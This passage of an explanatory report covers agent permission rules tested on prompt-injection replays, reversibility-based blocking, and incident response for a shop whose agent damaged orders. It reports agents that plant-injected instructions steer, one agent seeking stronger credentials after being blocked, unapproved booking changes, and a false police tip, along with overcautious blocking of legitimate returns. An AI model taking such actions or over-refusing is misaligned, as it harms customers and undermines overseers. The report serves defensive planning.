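The researchers also tested how such rules would have treated 2,158 recorded runs of agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 949 of the runs, someone had planted an instruction. The attack succeeded in 47 of these, and the researchers could identify the action responsible in 29 of the 47.

One comparison tested three rules for when an agent needs approval. The first requires approval before any action that writes. The second is a guard that also tracks what the agent has read. Once the agent has read any data, the guard treats every tool that can send data out as R4, unless all the destinations are on an approved list. The third requires approval only for the most severe actions.

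| Rule | Attack actions caught, of 29 | Requests for approval in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Most severe actions only | 9 | 1,087 |
| Any writing | 18 | 1,895 |
| Guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| Guard, with web reading treated as harmless | 18 | 1,891 |

The guard caught 11 more attack actions than the simple rule, with only nine more requests. But the whole gain came from treating web reading as a way to send data out. With web reading counted as ordinary reading, the guard caught 18, the same as the simple rule. The stricter treatment is reasonable because a web address can contain private data, but the result supports monitoring web reading more than it supports the classes themselves.

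A replay also can't show whether a person would have refused the action, or what the agent would have done next. The 29 cases exclude the 18 successful attacks that the researchers couldn't trace to a single action.

#### Refusing what has no inverse

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, go further and block an action if their program can't find a way to reverse it. Someone first writes down how each tool's effects can be undone, with a score between 0 and 1 for each step. An exact reversal scores close to 1, a cancellation with a fee scores less, and an irreversible step scores 0. A sequence is only as reversible as its weakest step:

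score = min(score of step 1, …, score of step n)

Two steps that score 0.99 and 0.855 give the sequence a score of 0.855, which passes the threshold of 0.80. Adding a step that scores 0 would lower the sequence's score to 0, and the program would block it.

Kang and colleagues tested how well six models completed simulated customer service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Blocking improved the average score in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. At the airline, four of the six models improved by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. The stronger agents often did worse. At the shop, gpt-oss-120B's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

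At the shop, the program most often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods. With gpt-oss-120B, it blocked returns 150 times. Customers may legitimately want a return or exchange, even though it is irreversible.

The airline gains may not come from the reversibility scores. When the researchers removed nearly all the airline's reversal rules, so that the program blocked almost every change, the gain was 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version in a similar test. They also did not measure how much harm the blocking prevented. So far, reversibility looks more useful for deciding when to ask than what to refuse.

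### The cost of narrow permissions

Asking also takes up staff time. In Waghmare and Sufi's replay, the guard produced about 1.6 requests for each harmless run. If the shop's agent handled 400 conversations a day at that rate, staff would have to answer about 630 requests, which would take three and a half hours at 20 seconds each. Only 119 of the 770 harmless runs that had originally succeeded would have finished without a request.

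People who answer hundreds of requests stop reading them closely. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor whose users approved 93% of the permission requests from its coding agent. This suggests that a bad request would often get through, though it doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests may have been reasonable. Approvers may also lack the information they need to judge a request. A staff member who saw the e-mail to Ben would have found a polite message about a late parcel, with nothing to show that the order was Anna's.

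Parkinson and colleagues propose to reduce the number of requests by giving each agent a budget. The agent starts with few rights and can borrow more for a limited time, within bounds its owner has set. Stronger rights cost more: in their example, reading costs 1, writing 3 and administration 9. The price also rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination. If it would hold a share *p* of that combination, the system multiplies the price by:

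1 / (1 − *p*)

The system lets an agent have at most two of three things: private data, untrusted content and an outward channel. Having one multiplies the price by 1.5, and having two multiplies it by 3. The agent can see these prices and choose a lower-priced route or give back rights it no longer needs, but nobody has yet tested whether agents would do so reliably.

Writing the rules is also difficult, because staff rarely know every operation a task will need. The shop could record its agent's calls for two weeks and then remove the rights the agent never used. This would remove most of the unneeded rights, but it might also remove a right the agent needs only at Christmas, and it would keep any right the agent had used by mistake.

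When a rule blocks an action, the agent should stop and hand the task to a person. Otherwise it may look for a more powerful credential, as happened in Kaya and colleagues' test shop.

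## In what order should a team contain, investigate and restore?

Permissions limit what an agent can damage, but a shop still needs a plan in case they are too broad. At 11:30 the agent's token still works, the payment provider can still cancel some of the refunds, and the damaged database contains both the evidence and the 500 new orders. Staff can increase the loss if they contain, investigate and restore in the wrong order.

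### What official guidance says

Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025), in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, revised NIST's main guide to incident response, known as SP 800-61. The 2012 version described a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and a review afterwards. This suited incidents that a separate team could finish in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so the 2025 revision spreads the work over six functions:

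| Function | Purpose | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Set policy and responsibilities | Name who may switch off the agent |
| Identify | Understand the risks | List the agent's tokens and what they reach |
| Protect | Put safeguards in place | Narrow the agent's rights and test the backups |
| Detect | Find and analyse possible incidents | Notice an unusual number of refunds |
| Respond | Act on the incident | Suspend the agent and save evidence |
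| Recover | Restore what the incident affected | Repair the 4,600 rows |

The first three functions run continuously, and the last three make up the response. Recovery can begin while the response is under way. The revision leaves out detailed procedures because they change too often, so it doesn't give a fixed order of steps. Its seven example incidents all involve an attacker, but its definition of an incident also covers violations of an organisation's own security policies, which would normally include what the shop's agent did.

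*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), published in May by six agencies from five countries, recommends having tested procedures for containing and recovering from an agent's compromise. It also recommends automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, and says organisations should reduce an agent's autonomy after failures.

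On 16 October NIST published ten voluntary practices for AI incident response with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA. They are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, but companies that only use agents can apply them too. A lawyer's summary in National Law Review, *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, lists practices that include shutting down the affected agent, pausing similar ones, revoking credentials, preserving evidence and verifying containment before a restart. The NIST document's title uses the term "super intelligence" because an executive order directs US agencies to use it for AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

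The practices define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed. They count prompt injection as an instruction, so an incident caused by a planted support note would fall outside the definition. At 11:30 the shop doesn't know whether there was such a note, but it has to suspend the agent either way and can classify the incident later.

### A timeline for the shop

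None of this guidance sets out a sequence for a shop whose agent has damaged its orders. The following timeline is an inference from it, with invented times:

| Start | Step | Owner | Move on when | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11:30 | Suspend the agent and its queued jobs; close the checkout | Engineer on duty | The tool server has logged no new calls for two minutes | Another program restarts the agent automatically |
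| 11:35 | Revoke the agent's tokens | System administrator | Every service refuses a test request | An open connection keeps working |
| 11:45 | Stop dependent automation | Operations manager | Every program that acts on order data has stopped | Staff forget a program that runs once an hour |
| 11:55 | Save the damaged state | Database administrator | The saved copy opens on another machine | The disk fills up halfway |
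| 12:20 | Restore into a separate copy | Database administrator | The copy ends just before 10:00 | Staff confuse local time with UTC and include an hour of damage |
| 13:00 | Verify the copy | Orders manager | Staff can explain every difference between the two databases | The totals match by coincidence |
| 13:30 | Repair the live rows and reconcile the 500 orders | Orders manager | 465 orders are ready to ship and 35 are on hold | A repair overwrites a customer's correction |
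| 14:00 | Reopen the checkout; settle the refunds and e-mails | Finance manager and privacy officer | Each case has an outcome or a named person working on it | Staff treat the incident as over once the database works |
| Days later | Return the agent to service with narrower rights | Manager responsible for the agent | A replay of the incident on a test copy does no damage | The agent resumes from an old checkpoint and repeats the refunds |

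One person in a small shop may own several steps, but somebody other than the database administrator should verify the restored copy.

Two parts of the 14:00 step can't wait. At 11:35 the finance manager should ask the payment provider to cancel any refunds it hasn't paid out, because it pays out more every minute. Somebody should also disable the order links in the 300 e-mails. The 72-hour deadline for notifying the data protection authority continues to run during these steps.

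#### Suspending the agent

Over its 90 minutes, the agent damaged about 51 rows a minute, sent an e-mail every 18 seconds and issued a wrong refund about every two minutes. If the managers spent an hour deciding whether to stop it, at this rate it would damage another 3,067 rows, send another 200 e-mails and issue another £800 in refunds.

An hour's delay is realistic, because an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take a production system offline "can still take an hour", according to Florian Roth, a security researcher quoted in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026). MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* reports that a November CISA alert about attackers who use agents advised organisations to designate who is authorised to contain an attack. The advice also suits incidents caused by an organisation's own agents,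 so the shop's engineer on duty should be able to suspend the agent without asking anyone.

A program could suspend the agent even sooner. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI enabled cyber attacks* (2026) recommends automated responses that are pre-approved, narrow in scope and reversible. Suspending one support agent meets all three conditions, because staff can switch it back on after a false alarm and customers only get a late answer. A program set to act when an agent changes 100 rows within five minutes would have stopped the shop's agent after about two minutes.

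Staff should pause the agent's container rather than delete it. They should also pause the queue of waiting jobs without emptying it, because it may contain genuine customer requests. If the agent has already passed e-mails to the e-mail service, staff need to cancel them there. The shop should also pause any other agents that use the same model, tools or instructions until it knows whether they have the same fault.

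#### Revoking its tokens

How quickly a revocation works depends on how the service checks tokens. Some services check each request with the token issuer, so they reject a revoked token at once. Others check only the token's digital signature and expiry time, and may accept a revoked token until it expires. For those services, the administrator has to block the agent at the service itself. An agent may also hold a refresh token, which it can use to get a new access token if the administrator revokes only the current one.

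Database connections need similar care. PostgreSQL checks a login when a connection opens, so disabling the login doesn't close existing connections. The administrator needs two commands, in this order:

`ALTER ROLE support_agent NOLOGIN;`

`SELECT pg_terminate_backend(pid) FROM pg_stat_activity WHERE usename = 'support_agent';`

The first command prevents new connections and the second ends the open ones. If they were run in the opposite order, the tool server could reconnect between them. Ending a connection also cancels any open transaction on it and releases that transaction's row locks. If staff only pause a container, it can hold those locks indefinitely.

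#### Stopping programs that use the damaged data

Other programs keep using the bad data. The warehouse prints labels with the wrong addresses, another program awards loyalty points for the £3 kettle, and a third links customers who don't live together. Revoking the agent's token doesn't stop them, because they don't need it. The operations manager should stop the warehouse first, because a parcel that leaves the building is an outside action.

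#### Verifying and reconciling

Suppose the database contained 20,000 orders just before 10:00. The damaged version should then contain 20,000 − 600 + 500 = 19,900, and the repaired one 20,500. A matching total is a weak check, because one missing order and one duplicate cancel out. Staff should also compare the order numbers, and then the values in each row.

Some changed rows may not match any of the agent's recorded calls. They may be corrections by customers, which the shop should keep, or damage that the agent's transcript doesn't show.

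After the repair, the 465 unaffected orders can go to the warehouse. The other 35 stay on hold while staff contact the customers or decide to honour the wrong price. The checkout doesn't need to stay closed for this, because new orders use the repaired data.

#### Returning the agent to service

The October practices recommend checking that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. The shop can run the agent's recorded tool calls against a test copy under the new permissions. The database should reject the deletions, and the e-mail tool should block any attempt to send one customer's details to another.

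This tests only for the same mistake. The shop might therefore have the agent draft replies for a week, with a person sending them, before letting it send anything itself. The practices also recommend recording the decision to restart and the remaining risk. At the shop, this should be done by a manager who can also decide not to bring the agent back.

### When the steps conflict

#### Revoking tokens and cancelling refunds

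Suppose the finance department's software uses the same payment token as the agent. If the administrator revokes the token at 11:35, finance can't cancel the pending refunds through that software until the software gets a new one.

If the agent may still be running or a thief may have the token, staff should revoke the token first, because whoever holds it can issue more refunds. MeriTalk cites research by the security company Elastic in which attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection. But if staff have confirmed that the agent has stopped and see no sign that the token has left the shop's systems, they can keep it for the few minutes it takes to create a replacement. The new token should let finance cancel refunds but not issue them.

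#### Restoring quickly and saving evidence

Saving the damaged database takes 25 minutes in the timeline. With the checkout closed, the shop misses about 139 orders in that time. It should still save the database first, because restoring the older data would permanently overwrite evidence, and the restore will have the same result half an hour later.

The order changes if waiting to restore data could injure someone. A hospital that can't see its patients' prescriptions should restore them immediately, preferably on another machine to preserve the evidence on the damaged disk. If it has no other machine, it should restore them to the damaged disk anyway, because patients' safety matters more than the evidence.

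#### Stopping the agent and watching it

Investigators sometimes leave an intruder active to learn more about the attack. Nelson and colleagues describe redirecting the intruder to a sandbox, an isolated system where staff can watch the intruder's activity. They advise discussing this with the legal department first, and warn that delaying containment can be dangerous because the intruder could compromise other systems.

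There is less reason to watch the shop's own agent. Staff already have its transcript and can run it again later on a test copy. If it stayed on the live system, it would keep sending e-mails that nobody can take back. Staff should stop it unless it is already cut off from all real customers, data and money.

Letting the agent repair its own damage is also a poor idea, because it would need the rights that staff have just revoked. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, an agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31%, but no response removed the faulty state. The sample includes only failed runs, so it is weak evidence of how often agents repair their mistakes.

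#### Closing too much

Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, warns that staff who don't know how far the damage extends may suspend the whole system unnecessarily. In slides for a NIST workshop, Saul (2026), who heads an incident response team at Amazon's cloud business, recommends drawing up a decision tree before an incident, showing what an organisation can isolate without breaking production and the consequences of doing nothing.

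For the shop, closing the checkout is the safer choice until staff can list the damaged rows, although it means missing about 333 orders an hour. Keeping it open and holding all parcels might be cheaper if only 7% of new orders used damaged data, as 35 of the 500 did, because about 23 orders an hour would be faulty. But staff don't know the 7% figure at 11:30, and the agent may have altered something worse than a price. Once they have the list, they can hide the affected products and reopen early if the repair takes longer than planned.

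### How much loss and delay the shop can accept

Companies usually set two recovery targets before an incident. The recovery point objective (RPO) is the largest amount of recent work they accept losing, measured in time. The recovery time objective (RTO) is the longest service outage they accept.

Suppose the shop's staff could re-enter 50 lost orders by hand, using payment records and confirmation e-mails. At 500 orders in 90 minutes, the RPO is:

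50 ÷ (500 ÷ 90) = 9 minutes

If the shop can also afford to miss 1,000 orders while the checkout is closed, the RTO is:

1,000 ÷ (500 ÷ 90) = 180 minutes, or 3 hours

In the timeline, the checkout closes at 11:30 and reopens at 14:00. The shop misses about 833 orders in those 2.5 hours and meets its RTO with half an hour to spare.

Whether it meets the RPO depends on the recovery method. A full restore loses everything since the last clean copy, so the loss has two parts:

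| Method | From clean copy to first mistake | From first mistake to discovery | Work lost | Within 9 minutes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the 02:00 snapshot | 8 hours | 1.5 hours | 9.5 hours | No |
| Replay the log to just before 10:00 | Almost none | 1.5 hours | 1.5 hours | No |
| Remove only the agent's changes | – | – | None, but 35 orders need correcting | Yes |

More frequent backups shorten the gap between the last backup and a failure, but not the time staff take to notice the failure. If a shop archives its log every minute, it can meet a nine-minute recovery point objective (RPO) after a disk failure, which staff notice at once. After an agent makes a mistake that isn't obvious, a full restore to a point before the mistake would meet the RPO only if staff noticed within nine minutes.

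The support agent needs its own RTO. Staff can answer customers' questions for several days, so the shop doesn't need to rush to restore the agent when the checkout reopens.

Neither target covers the e-mails or refunds. For those, the shop could set a limit on the time between the agent's first wrong action and its suspension. With a five-minute limit, the agent would have sent about 17 e-mails and issued two refunds.

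### What a restoration drill should test

Nelson and colleagues give high priority in incident response to creating, protecting, maintaining and testing backups. Opening a backup on another machine proves that the file isn't corrupt, but not that the shop could carry out the timeline, so a drill also needs to test three other things.

The person on duty may not have access to the backups, or the key that decrypts them may be stored on the failed server. Restoring a database can also bring back old permissions. If staff restore a PostgreSQL server to its state just before 10:00, the `support_agent` login is active again and can delete orders. Switching the shop to this copy undoes the 11:35 revocation. The drill should therefore include trying to connect with the old login after the restore.

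If nobody uses the test shop after the simulated mistake, restoring the whole database looks perfect because there are no later orders to lose. Staff should damage some rows, then place 20 test orders, two of them at a wrong price, before starting the recovery. They pass if all 20 orders survive and they find the two that need correcting.

When a restored database starts, the shop's ordinary programs may treat completed work as unfinished and repeat it. For example, an order from 09:58 may be marked "confirmation not sent" although the customer received the e-mail at 10:01. The drill should use a simulated payment provider and e-mail server that count requests. If the restore alone causes 15 e-mails or a second refund, staff can find the fault without affecting a customer.

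Staff should time the drill from the first simulated mistake, because a test that starts with the backup already chosen leaves out the slowest decisions. The payment provider and the hosting company should also take part, at least by answering calls to the phone numbers in the plan.

### Incidents across several organisations

The shop can't complete the timeline alone, because other companies hold some of the records. Each company can also restore only its own systems. Nelson and colleagues note that partner organisations in such an incident are usually peers with no authority over one another.

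Sometimes the affected organisation doesn't run an agent. Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes an AI assistant that made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system and removed another customer from a waiting list. The agent couldn't reverse the removal, so whoever runs the booking system would have to find out about it and then restore her place.

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that four AI companies disclosed between July and October 2026. About half of the incidents reached an outside party. The author objects that the October practices don't address these victims. The practices are written for the organisation running the agent, though they do recommend that it notify affected parties and share timelines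 and transcripts with them.

According to TechRadar, when a vendor hosts the agent, the vendor holds the agent's transcript and the customer holds the audit logs of its own systems. Each side should act without waiting for the other's evidence. The organisation that runs the agent should stop it, and the affected organisation should block the credentials it used. They can then compare times in UTC, network addresses and request numbers. OpenAI and Hugging Face did this only after investigating separately.

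Affected organisations need to keep their own logs because a warning may arrive late. According to TechRadar, Anthropic said that a false tip one of its models sent to Philadelphia police in July went undetected for 72 days.

Restoration also needs an agreed order when systems exchange data. Suppose a courier's system copied 25 of the wrong addresses from the shop before 11:30, and sends address updates back every hour. If the shop repairs its database first, the next update could overwrite the repairs with the wrong addresses. The two companies should therefore:

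1. Pause the exchange in both directions.
2. Let the shop repair its own database.
3. Send the courier the 25 corrected addresses.
4. Have the courier confirm the corrections and identify any parcels already on their way.
5. Resume the exchange, and check the 25 addresses again after the first update.

The shop can't order the courier to do any of this during an incident, so their contract should already say who can pause the exchange, whom to call and how quickly each company must hand over its logs. Nelson and colleagues also suggest authorising service providers in advance to contain certain incidents automatically. For example, the shop could let its payment provider block refunds above a set number an hour, even if nobody at the shop has noticed a problem.
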